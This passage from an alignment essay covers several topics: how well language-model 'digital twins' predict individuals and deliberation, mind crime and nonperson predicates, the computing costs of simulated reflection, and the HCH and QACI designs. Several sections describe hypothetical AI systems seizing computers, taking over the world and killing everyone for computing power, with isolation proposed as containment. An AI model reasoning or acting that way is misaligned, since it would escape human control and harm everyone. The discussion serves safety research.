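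*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, and showed that figures like these mostly measure how well a model predicts the average. Suppose people rate the ban on cars 60 out of 100 on average, and Ruth rates it 40. A model that predicts 60 for everyone uses no information about Ruth, yet it will look accurate if most people are near 60. Always giving the average beat the language models on all four datasets tested, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This rule has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which an AI considering a strange future may not have. Even so, the result shows that a high score doesn't require any knowledge of the individual.

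The deviations test whether a model can predict what sets Ruth apart. Some of Ruth's deviation would change if someone asked her again a month later, and no model can be expected to predict that part. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations is stable. The language model's predictions explained 5.28% of the variance, or about 9% of what is stable. Almost all of the stable part concerns particular questions, like Ruth's opinion of parking rules, rather than a general habit of giving high or low ratings. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

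It recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part for ten questions about whether people support certain policies, but less than 1% for the other 29 questions. Opinions about policy are closer to what an AI would need to know about Ruth, so the average result may be too pessimistic. But a quarter is still far too little for an AI to work out which of two laws she would prefer when her neighbours disagree about them.

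Other recent studies have found similar results. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from texts those people had written, and the predictions usually stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports better figures for 500 participants in a long-running German survey, with a best accuracy of 78.8% and a best correlation of 0.59 on 183 held-out questions. Such figures are hard to compare between papers. A correlation across one person's answers can be high just because the model knows which items most people rate highly, whereas a correlation across people on one question requires the model to tell those people apart.

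Organizing the same data better helps only a little. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted each person's answers into their background, how they make decisions and what they care about. In a test on 100 people, this improved accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the raw answers.

### Questions of a new kind

A twin might do well on held-out questions because they resemble the ones it was given. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy, luxury goods and misinformation. The researchers then compared each person's responses with their twin's.

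| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, so it measures whether the twins of people who give high ratings also give high ratings. The extra information raised the correlation but hardly improved accuracy. Even a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' group averages were off by about a third of the spread in people's answers, and Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes them roughly as informative as a survey of ten real people.

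The twins also erred in a consistent direction. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented and found targeted advertising less intrusive, which fits a general view of technology as safe and under human control. This bias is worrying in a model meant to help an AI decide what people would want from AI, and consulting more twins would not remove it.

The twins were also unrealistically accurate, giving perfect answers to factual questions that people often get wrong and avoiding some common errors of reasoning. This would matter less for a proposal like CEV, which is based on what Ruth would want if she knew more. But a better-informed Ruth would still have her own attachments and dislikes, which the twins predicted poorly.

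Some apparent successes may come from memory. People tend to keep whichever option a form has preselected, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the famous experiment was in their training text. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that memory may also explain results on the classic tasks in Twin-2K-500, and says its own results don't show that twins would generalize to genuinely new subjects. A more favourable study, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), claims success with new people and new products, but only in predicting whether somebody would buy a product at a given price.

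Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built the model Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), on records of psychology experiments. The records covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it hadn't trained on better than both the original Llama and the models psychologists had designed for that experiment. The researchers also report accurate predictions when they changed an experiment's story or structure, and in some entirely new domains.

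Critics dispute what Centaur's success means. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that the model has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, their argument is that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts in its training data instead of responding to what the questions mean. This matters for value specification because a shortcut that works for laboratory gambling tasks may fail when the AI describes an unfamiliar future.

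*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. An AI that only needs Ruth's answers could accept that, unless it has to trust the model in situations where nobody can check its predictions. Centaur does capture some differences between people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also criticises the model, notes that in one decision task it reproduced the division between people who plan ahead and those who repeat whatever was rewarded last time.

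Predicting Ruth's next choice from her real previous choices is easier than generating all of her choices, since the model's mistakes don't accumulate. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur in both ways and concluded that it can't yet stand in for a participant from beginning to end. Peng and colleagues also built their twins on Centaur, and these did worse than the twins built on an ordinary language model, perhaps because Centaur's base model, Llama, was older or because the question format was unfamiliar.

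### When people change their minds

To learn Ruth's considered view, an AI needs a model that responds to arguments as she does. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale test of whether language models can do this. The researchers asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three comments from an online debate on each topic and then gave their opinion again. Six language models simulated every participant from a description of that person's demographics and personality.

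The models predicted participants' final opinions fairly well when also given their real starting opinions. On a five-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on average, and five of the six models had no clear bias in either direction. But people often kept their starting opinion, so including it gave the models most of the answer. Models that had to guess the starting opinion failed to predict the final one.

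The simulated people also changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, drifted towards neutral answers, and found different comments convincing. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a long discussion starts from the errors of the one before. Ruth's reflection would have far more rounds than any discussion researchers have simulated.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on real records of persuasion and found that they agreed only slightly with people about whether an argument had changed someone's mind. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, instead built a simulated listener that keeps an explicit list of beliefs, links them by probabilities and updates them after every message. Its changes of belief scored 81 for how human they looked,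 compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary language models. The test didn't measure whether the listener could predict a particular person, but the result suggests that some of these failures come from how people use language models and would not affect every coarse model.

### The closest test of reflection

Nobody has the correct answers needed to test whether a model can predict the results of long reflection. To find out what Ruth would think after 500 years, researchers would have to observe her for 500 years. They could follow real people for a few decades, but those people's opinions would change because of illness, money and family as well as any reflection they did. Past changes in moral opinion have the same problem. A model trained only on text written before 1800 might correctly predict that later generations would condemn slavery, but those generations went through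 elections, wars and economic changes as well as having more time to think.

Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, come closest to measuring people's considered judgements. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes their purpose as learning what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Participants give their opinions, study the issue, discuss it and give their opinions again. Their average opinion often changes substantially.

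Jang and colleagues used a real poll of this type. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers had each of six models simulate 498 panellists, using real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated panellists answered the survey, read summaries of the arguments on both sides, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

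| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| All six models | 28.7 to 89.0 | 34.0 to 63.3 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction by a clear margin, but all six simulations ended with a majority against it. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have been off by 2.2 percentage points, much less than any of the simulations. The models could report the real outcome when the researchers asked them directly, but this did not help them simulate the participants.

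A designer couldn't tell from a thoughtful transcript whether a simulated Ruth was reflecting as the real one would. In the discussions, the simulated citizens gave reasons, answered one another and often changed sides. But when the researchers reran the debates with everyone unable to see what the others wrote, the final results were within 9 percentage points of the originals. In another test, the simulated citizens were less likely to change sides if an argument came from a fellow participant than if it had no named source. When the researchers told them the argument was their own, 81% to 93% changed sides.

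The test was limited because it gave the simulated panellists only five facts about the people they represented, whereas Park and colleagues' study used two-hour interviews. The simulated debates were also much shorter than the panel's three-day session, which included talks by experts. The test covered only one poll, and because the panel's final answers are public only as totals, the researchers couldn't check whether the right simulated panellists changed their minds. A future study could repeat the test with interviews, newer models and a poll in which opinion moved a lot. Even if a model passed, it would have predicted the effect of only three days' discussion, and 500 years is about 60,000 times as long.

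When models have survey data to learn from, they mostly get the direction of group differences right. They recover about a tenth of what is stable and specific in an individual's answers, and their answers to new questions correlate only weakly with those of the people they simulate. In the one comparison with a real deliberation, they predicted the wrong majority. There is no score for predicting the results of long reflection, and it would be optimistic to expect a better one. The available measures can't be combined into a single curve of accuracy from easy questions to hard ones.

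### What a simulated answer costs

These models fail for lack of accuracy, not computing. A common rule of thumb is that a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A transcript of 6,500 words is roughly 8,700 tokens. For a model of Centaur's size to read it and give a short answer therefore takes about

2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 8,700 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

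That is about as much computation as emulating a brain for one second at Carlsmith's central figure, or for a thousandth of a second at the rounded figure for spiking neurons. An actual run gives a similar number. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Centaur simulated 25 participants in each of 50 experiments, with about 96 choices per participant. Those 120,000 choices took an estimated 24 hours on a single Nvidia H200 chip, or 0.7 seconds each. The model of European populations can run on a laptop.

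At 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per answer, an AI could ask 1,000 simulated people about each of the million versions of the council's law for 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. This is less than 1% of the largest published training run of 2025, and one five-hundredth of what ten-minute conversations with the least demanding emulations would take. Having a simulated Ruth think aloud for 500 years without a break, at 200 tokens a minute, would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the computation needed to look back at her earlier thoughts, but nobody has any reason to believe that the simulation would reach the conclusion Ruth would.

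Collecting the information about each person is inexpensive too. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first set of surveys. Paying everyone alive the same amount would cost about $490 billion, less than 6% of the cost of mapping one human brain at $100 per neuron.

### What a far more capable system might do

Newer language models are far better than older ones at mathematics and programming, but so far they have been little better at predicting individuals. Peng and colleagues got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than from the older GPT-4.1. In the later version of Park and colleagues' paper, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 69.4% of the survey questions correctly using interviews alone. The model in the original version scored 68.85%, though the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions. Since these results come from particular models,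 a far more capable AI might still do much better.

One possible reason is that companies train their models to be helpful assistants, not to imitate particular people. But training on people's answers has not reliably solved the problem. Ahn and colleagues examined two models trained this way, and both recovered less of what is specific to a person than they had before the training. One reproduced the variety in people's answers better, but it assigned the unusual answers to the wrong people.

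Other findings suggest that predictions could improve a lot. Ahn and colleagues gave a simple statistical method the same records that the Twin-2K-500 twins had used, along with other people's answers to the question. It explained 15.35% of the variance in people's deviations, almost three times as much as the language model. So the records contain information that the model either failed to use or could not interpret without other people's answers. A powerful AI could also gather much better records by talking to Ruth every day for years, noticing where its predictions went wrong, and asking her about those subjects. The 58% recovered from people's earlier answers shows that a lot of what makes them differ is stable enough to learn.

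Some of the remaining error wouldn't matter, because the proposals aren't meant to capture how someone happens to feel on a particular day. More than a third of the variance in people's deviations came from changes between one occasion and the next, and even an emulation couldn't predict this part without knowing each person's mood and circumstances at the time.

These studies show that today's coarse models are not accurate enough, which is a weaker claim than premise 2. They don't show that only an emulation would predict people better, because nobody has an emulation of a person to compare with the language models. A more capable AI could test its own coarse models on group averages, individuals and new questions, and might do very well on all of them. But it could not check its predictions about centuries of reflection, and neither could the people who had to decide whether to trust it.

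## When an accurate simulation might itself be a person

If coarse models of Ruth are still too inaccurate, an AI that needs to know her considered view has a reason to use more detailed ones. But a model detailed enough to think as Ruth does might also feel as she does. Running it could then create a person who suffers, and deleting it could kill that person.

### Mind crime

Bostrom discussed this danger in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it mind crime. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines mind crime as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes, and lists it among the three basic ways Bostrom thought a superintelligence project could end in catastrophe. An AI could commit mind crime without affecting anything outside its own hardware. Thomas (2017) describes in *On mindcrime* a superintelligence that simulates people to learn about their psychology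 and puts them through cruel experiments. Because it runs on electronics, it could do harm far faster than any human.

Yudkowsky argued in his December 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates* that an AI could also create such a simulation by accident. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed by calculating where Uranus should be from moment to moment and finding it elsewhere. Predicting people accurately may likewise require a model that steps through their thoughts. If someone asked such a model of Ruth whether she was conscious, it would answer yes, for much the same reason that Ruth does. The AI would also compare many candidate models and delete those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky imagined that there might be trillions of these candidates, and that some might be people.

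Arbital's *Mindcrime* points out that a model of Ruth could still be a person even if it is too inaccurate to be Ruth.

Yudkowsky had already addressed the problem in the FAQ of his 2004 essay on CEV, though he told readers to ask him again in a year. He said that he could imagine people approximately without creating new ones. He accepted that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals, but hoped that it could still predict humanity as a whole. He was more worried that the ban might bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. To obey the ban, the AI would need to know which simulations people would decide are sentient, but the ban might stop it from working that out.

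So both of the designers' options seem bad. A coarse model is probably safe to run but may misrepresent Ruth's values, while an emulation might represent them accurately but have moral claims of its own.

### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky's 2008 post calls for a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would apply to a program before running it. The test would return either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person.

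If the test fails to clear a harmless program, the AI loses a useful model and has to find another. But if it clears a program that is a person, the AI may create and delete that person many times. If the AI considered a trillion models that are people, and the test wrongly cleared one in a million of them, the AI would run a million people.

Yudkowsky would let the AI run a program as soon as any one test had cleared it as not being a person, so adding more tests helps only if none of them ever clears a person by mistake. If each of ten tests wrongly cleared 1% of simulated people, and their mistakes were independent, about 10% of simulated people would get past at least one test.

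A one-sided test might be easier to find than a full theory of consciousness, because it only needs some property that every person must have. For instance, if researchers knew that no one could be conscious without a memory that lasts more than an instant, the AI could safely run any program that lacked such a memory. But the test must also identify some programs that model people well as not being people. A test that always returned "Don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test beyond trivial ones.

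Arbital's entry explains why a good test is hard to find. Even a class of programs that seems harmless, such as simulations of gravity, may contain exceptions, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer and run a person. An AI that searches for the most accurate model the test allows is also especially likely to find a person the test has missed, just as a search through a million plans favours those that are rated too highly. The test must also avoid creating a person itself. Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment that if the test runs a program to ask whether it feels conscious, the harm may be done before it answers.

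An AI could try to work out which simulations are people by predicting what people would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, but according to Arbital, making that prediction is unusually likely to involve mind crime. A commenter disagreed, arguing that even a primitive understanding of someone's views is enough to avoid the worst offences. An AI that served Ruth's idealized judgement would soon realize that she might object to being simulated, and it could ask her about doubtful cases. Another participant replied that the AI might be unable to learn where the boundary lies without crossing it. The commenter's suggestion works for a clear case such as a full emulation, which the AI could avoid until people had decided what to do. It helps less with the many models between a questionnaire and an emulation.

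### Does accuracy bring moral status with it?

An AI would have to choose between a safe model and an accurate one only if a program's moral status rises with its fidelity. A lookup table shows that it doesn't have to. A table of Ruth's ratings for the million or so versions of the council's law would fit on a phone. At a minute per version and eight hours a day, the living Ruth could complete it in about six years. The table would then give her judgement on every version, but few people would think it could suffer.

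But a table can't replace an emulation in an open conversation. In ten minutes, a questioner might speak 750 words. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, the table would need entries for 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A short table of the verdicts she would reach after 500 years of reflection would also be harmless, but filling it in might not be if the AI had to simulate her to do so.

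A language model that plays Ruth has much lower fidelity, as the survey experiments showed. It might write that it is frightened of losing the bakery because those words are likely in text about a baker, so they are weak evidence of fear. Yet a language model could have interests unrelated to the person it plays. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Antony, a successor to present models. Antony has a global workspace, a central store whose contents are available to its systems for language, perception and reasoning. According to a leading theory, this sort of sharing is enough to make a system conscious. Antony might therefore have moral claims even if it could not predict what Ruth would think of a ban on cars. If moral status depends instead on desires or agency, as other theories hold, Antony might have it without being conscious.

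The case for moral status is strongest for a neuron-level emulation. Bradley and Saad's main example is Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. They think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. In Hibbard's poll, asking 1,000 emulated people about each of a million laws would take a billion conversations. If each conversation used a fresh copy that counted as a separate person, even a 1% chance would mean creating an expected ten million people.

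Emma's case also shows that a program could suffer without being accurate. Early in her development, her mental processes resemble dreaming or psychosis, and Bradley and Saad think she plausibly has emotions and conscious thoughts. In their story, she needs millions of subjective years of trial and error before she can think coherently. A botched emulation of Ruth might likewise be in distress while revealing nothing about Ruth's values. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain an emulation needs, so there might be many such failures before the first one that works.

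On some views, even a perfect emulation would feel nothing. If consciousness requires biology, the designers could question a simulated Ruth without harming anyone. On other theories, consciousness depends on the hardware, which arguably rules it out on conventional computers whatever program they run. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, 22% of philosophers of mind rejected or leaned towards rejecting consciousness in future AI systems, while 50% accepted it or leaned that way. With philosophers this divided, a designer who relied on the biological view would be taking a serious moral risk, though the survey doesn't show who is right.

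### Questioning a simulation and doing nothing else to it

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers plausibly wrong her while they shape her goals and prepare her for work. They don't consider a simulation that exists only to answer questions. The closest thing in their story is short-lived copies that each solve part of a problem, report the answer and disappear. Here is how the ten wrongs might apply to a simulated Ruth.

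| Possible wrong | If the designers only ask her questions |
|---|---|
| Creation | They create her to get an answer, not for her own sake |
| Destruction | Applies if they delete her afterwards |
| Suffering | Depends on the question and on her living conditions |
| Deception | They could tell her what she is, though this might change her answers |
| Brainwashing | They have a reason to avoid it, since it would spoil the answer |
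| Surveillance | They need only her answer, but may want to watch her thoughts to check it |
| Exploitation | Serious if she works unpaid for 500 years, much less so for ten minutes |
| Confinement | She can't leave the simulation |
| Stunting | Mostly avoidable, unless they limit her abilities to keep her like the original |
| Disenfranchisement | Her answer may help to decide the future, but she may have no say in her own treatment |

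Value specification avoids some of the wrongs done to Emma, because the designers want to learn Ruth's values, not change them. How serious the remaining wrongs are depends largely on how long the simulation runs. When a ten-minute copy ends, the living Ruth still has nearly all of its memories and plans, so the loss may be more like forgetting ten minutes than like dying. A simulated Ruth who has thought for 500 years has centuries of memories that nobody else shares, and perhaps friends inside the simulation, so deleting her looks much more like killing. Christiano's design would therefore raise a more serious problem for each person, but Hibbard's would involve far more people.

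### Consent, comfort and pausing

Ruth could agree to the simulation before technicians scan her brain. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent, partly because her makers shape the mind that would consent. This doubt doesn't apply to an adult volunteer, whose values were her own before the project began. But if the copy is a new person, Ruth has consented on someone else's behalf. Even if the copy remembers agreeing and still approves, she may change her mind in year 40, so she would need a way to stop. If she did stop, the designers might not get the answer they built her to provide. Hibbard's poll would need consent from billions of people, with parents both answering and consenting for young children.

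Pleasant conditions could prevent some of the suffering, but not all of it in Hibbard's poll, because the AI may have to show a simulated Ruth a future in which her daughter is starving in order to learn how she would rate it. A written description would be kinder but less informative. Happiness at other times doesn't necessarily make up for harm, either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. They add that a gift to one person can't repair a wrong to another, so a happy final version of Ruth would not compensate the earlier, failed versions.

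The designers might instead make the simulated person enjoy her situation. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to enjoy diving into the sun. Doing the same to a simulated Ruth would defeat the purpose of the simulation, because her altered desires would no longer be a good guide to what the real Ruth wants.

A simulation that is paused rather than deleted can still be restarted. At the roadmap's spiking level, one brain takes up 8,000 terabytes, which a large project could store. A billion copies would take 8 trillion terabytes, although copies of the same person could share most of their data. Bradley and Saad object that saving backups reduces wrongful destruction but increases wrongful creation, and ask what would ensure that nobody eventually deletes the backups. A copy that nobody ever restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one, so pausing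 is a real improvement only if the designers also commit resources to running the copies later, in conditions the copies would accept.

Some people would accept the harm because the stakes are so high. One option on Arbital's list is to ignore the problem until humanity spreads to other stars, on the grounds that the harm before then would be small compared with everything at stake. Bradley and Saad are sceptical of such arguments because many historical atrocities harmed outsiders to benefit the group in power.

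### When reasoning becomes running

The AI could also estimate Ruth's verdict without simulating her. A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* suggested that the test should forbid certain *methods* of considering a model. The AI could then reason about the abstract properties of a program that would be a person, as long as it didn't run the program. For example, it could predict from general facts about people that Ruth would object to poisoning the city's water, using reasoning that doesn't resemble an hour of her life.

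More detailed reasoning about Ruth could amount to running an emulation of her. Suppose the AI writes a proof of what an emulation of Ruth would say in a ten-minute conversation. The first line gives the state of every simulated neuron, and each later line derives their states one millisecond after the line before. The proof takes 600,000 of these steps, and the AI has to do all the calculations that the emulation would have done. Calling those calculations a proof rather than a simulation probably makes no difference to whether they create a person.

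Most reasoning would fall somewhere between these examples. Arbital's entry notes that an efficient model might track the probabilities of many possible mental states without representing one exact human, but that its calculations could still resemble a person's closely enough to be conscious. Yudkowsky made a similar point about models that replace some details with abstractions. If an AI summarized Ruth's digestion and balance but calculated her grief in full, someone might still be grieving.

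Whether the AI creates a person may depend on whether its reasoning skips the steps in which Ruth would think and feel, as the formula for adding the numbers up to a million skips nearly all of the additions. Nobody knows which steps those are. If skipping them does matter, the verdicts that are easiest to predict without following Ruth's thoughts are also the safest to predict, and the AI is most likely to create someone when it computes an exact answer to a question that has no shortcut.

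## How limited computing power changes the proposals

An AI that can't run the computation that defines its goal could try to get more computers. In the 2012 LessWrong thread about Christiano's design, one participant accepted that the AI need not run the simulation in principle but feared that it might have to in practice. If so, he wrote, it "might eat the universe" to get enough computing power. Taking resources on that scale could kill Ruth, the person whose wants the AI was built to learn.

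### When more computing is worth having

How strongly the AI would want more computing depends on the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. If U(a) is the rating Ruth's verdict would give to action a, the value of learning the verdict is

E[max U(a)] − max E[U(a)]

The first term is the value the AI expects if it learns the verdict and then picks the best action, and the second is the value it expects if it has to pick immediately.

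In the earlier example about population ethics, leaving the question open had an expected rating of 90. If the AI knew Ruth's verdict, it could create whichever population she favoured, small or large, and get 100, so the information is worth 10 points. If it couldn't leave the question open, the best it could expect would be 70, and the information would be worth 30. An AI therefore has the strongest reason to seize computers when its candidate goals require very different actions and no compromise does well under most of them.

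Suppose the AI could run the simulation only by turning the Earth into computers, which would kill everyone. Afterwards it would create whichever population Ruth favoured. If her verdict would rate that whole course of events at 20, the AI does much better by leaving the question open. It can work this out without a simulation, since it already has good reason to think she would object to the killing. It doesn't need to be certain of this, because it would go ahead only if it thought there was more than an 87.5% chance that she wouldn't mind and would rate the result at 100.

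This protection covers only what the AI already knows is valuable. If its early estimate of Ruth's values included survival but not freedom, it might keep people alive but lock them up and take their power stations.

A computer with 10²⁰ FLOP/s could simulate 500 years of Ruth's thought at the roadmap's spiking level in about five years, so the AI would not need the universe's resources. Christiano's definition is more worrying because no physical machine could finish the computation, and however much hardware the AI had, it might still improve its estimate a little by adding more. The improvements would probably get smaller.

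### Acting before the goal is known

An AI with little computing power could start with steps that are good under nearly all its candidate goals. It might prevent a pandemic, ask Ruth about decisions that affect her, and put off anything it couldn't undo. As its hardware improved, it would run more detailed models on the questions its coarse models had left unresolved, and revise its plans.

Suppose the AI is 60% confident that Ruth would support the ban on cars after long reflection. She would rate the right permanent decision at 100 and the wrong one at 0, so tearing up the roads now has an expected rating of 60. The city could instead put up movable barriers for a year, which would lower her rating by 5 points. If the AI expects to be 95% confident of the right answer by then, waiting has an expected rating of 95 − 5 = 90. If it expects to learn nothing in that year, waiting has an expected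 rating of only 60 − 5 = 55, and it should act now.

A poor early estimate can make this approach fail in several ways. All the candidate goals may leave out the same thing, as the models without fatigue did, so that a harmful step looks good under all of them. An AI that puts too much weight on keeping options open might also stop people from doing ordinary but irreversible things, such as demolishing buildings and having children. Waiting can also be harmful. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that could prevent most of those deaths but spent five years refining its goal first would let up to 300 million people die.

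These dangers are smaller if the AI's early steps are modest and people can object to them. An early AI then needs to know that Ruth would want to stay alive, stay free and be consulted, which is far easier to learn than her final view on population ethics. This approach brings back the incomplete list of values that indirect normativity was supposed to replace, but the list is only needed until the AI can do better.

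### Fewer people and less time

Designers can also make the defining computation smaller, most simply by simulating fewer people. Simulating a random sample of 1,000 people instead of everyone alive cuts the computing by a factor of about eight million, with little loss of accuracy in the average. But a group that makes up one in 10,000 of the population has a 90% chance of having nobody in the sample, so the simulation could miss that a law would ruin its members' lives. Simulating one person instead of 1,000 cuts the computing by another factor of 1,000 but makes the future depend on that person's peculiarities. A critic of indirect normativity pointed out that each person would overlook problems that others would notice, so a safe design might need a great many simulated people. He added that a larger group is more likely to fail because of its own social pressures.

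Shortening the reflection reduces the computing needed in direct proportion, and it gives small errors less time to grow. An emulation running a thousand times faster than life would finish one year of thought in about nine hours. The designers would lose whatever Ruth would have worked out in the other 499 years, but they could test the model. The living Ruth could take a year off to study the question, and they could compare her conclusion with the model's.

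### Many copies with a day each

Christiano later suggested a way to get a lot of thought from short episodes. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person who can ask a machine questions. The machine answers exactly as that person would after consulting the same machine. Suppose Ruth has one day to decide about the ban. She asks the machine how the ban would affect deliveries and children with asthma. Each question goes to a copy of Ruth, who also has a day and can pass parts of the question to more copies.

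If every copy asks ten questions and the process stops five levels below the original, it uses

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111

copies of Ruth, who do about 304 years of thinking between them. The copies on each level can work at the same time, so if each level takes a day, the answer is ready in six subjective days. This gets round the problem that one person's long reflection can't be divided among many chips. But the total number of operations is the same as for 304 years of one emulation, and the hardware must be able to run 100,000 emulations at once.

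Christiano also described versions that a real system could carry out, which reduce the total computation. In one, a prediction program P replaces the copies. Ruth answers a question after consulting P, P learns to predict her answer, and the improved P then helps her with harder questions. Eventually P can predict the answer Ruth and her assistant would give in a single step, without running the tree of copies.

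The result can't be more capable than P itself, and Christiano suspected that it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between caution and ability, because if Ruth refuses to rely on answers she can't check, she is more likely to get what she wants but will accomplish less. A copy with one day can report her conclusion about one paper on air pollution, but she can't gain expertise that takes a decade of experience.

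A commenter on *Humans consulting HCH* noted that many sets of answers probably satisfy the definition, some of them weird, because it requires only that the machine's answers match what Ruth would say after hearing them. If Ruth always trusts the machine on some question, for instance, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the definition. Stopping after a fixed number of levels solves this, since the copies at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves.

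Short episodes also weaken premise 1 of the cost objection, because designers can ask the living Ruth some of the same questions, give her a day to answer, and compare her answers with P's predictions. This check is only partial, since the questions deep in the tree may be unlike any she has been asked.

### One week at a time

Tamsin Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, also uses short episodes but defines them without a model of anybody's brain. QACI stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". With Ruth as the person who answers, it would work like this:

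1. Before anyone switches on the AI, a computer generates several gigabytes of random data. The file is so long that the same data is very unlikely to occur anywhere else.
2. Ruth opens the file at once. If it contained a readable question, she would spend a week on it and save an answer with a special signature. It contains only noise, so she goes home.
3. The AI's goal refers to what would have happened otherwise. A mathematical definition picks out the possible worlds that contain this file, replaces the file with a question, follows each world forward and looks for Ruth's signed answer.
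4. The opening question asks for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. Ruth can answer it, or write a note that becomes the question for another week. This continues until one of her answers says that she has finished.
5. The AI looks for an action that it expects to get a high score, outputs that action and stops. Leake expects the action to be launching a better AI.

Many different programs could be used to find the file in a world, and a contrived one could contain a made-up answer. Leake and Persson's definition in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* therefore gives less weight to programs that are complicated or take a long time to run.

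This design doesn't require scanning a brain, and no version of Ruth has to spend centuries in a simulation. It can also tolerate accidents. If a lorry hits Ruth in one of the hypothetical weeks, the next week can use answers from other weeks that ran in parallel. If each week fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, three parallel weeks all fail once in 8,000 cases. Parallel weeks don't correct a misconception that Ruth has in all of them.

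As with HCH, experience doesn't carry over from one week to the next. Five hundred years would take about 26,000 weeks, and Ruth starts each one knowing nothing of the earlier weeks except what is in the notes. If she spends two days of every week reading the notes, that uses more than a quarter of the time.

QACI makes the defining computation enormously larger, since the definition covers whole universes from their beginnings. Leake answers that the AI only has to guess the result, just as people can guess what a friend is thinking about without computing the history of the world, and that it could ask people for help. The guess still has to be good, so QACI depends on the same untested forecasts of long reflection as Christiano's 2012 definition.

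The AI also lacks the restraint that would stop other AIs from seizing computers. It isn't told that its mathematics describes the world it lives in. It tries only to output a high-scoring action, so human survival affects how it scores an action but not how it behaves while working out which action to output. According to Leake, such an AI would take over the world and kill everyone for more computing power if it could. She plans to isolate it so thoroughly that it can influence the world only through the action it outputs. A commenter objected that an AI under so many constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all, and wanted a system whose abilities people could increase gradually. Nobody has built the AI, and Orthogonal, the research organization where Leake developed QACI, treats designing it as the other half of the plan.

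### Simulating a public debate

Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested a much less ambitious design in *A proposal for importing society's values*. It starts from citizens' panels like those in deliberative polls. A reasonably representative panel costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while AI systems face millions of questions that involve values. At $300,000 each, a million panels would cost $300 billion. Leike would have language models imitate the panels:

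1. Researchers collect questions that involve values, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion.
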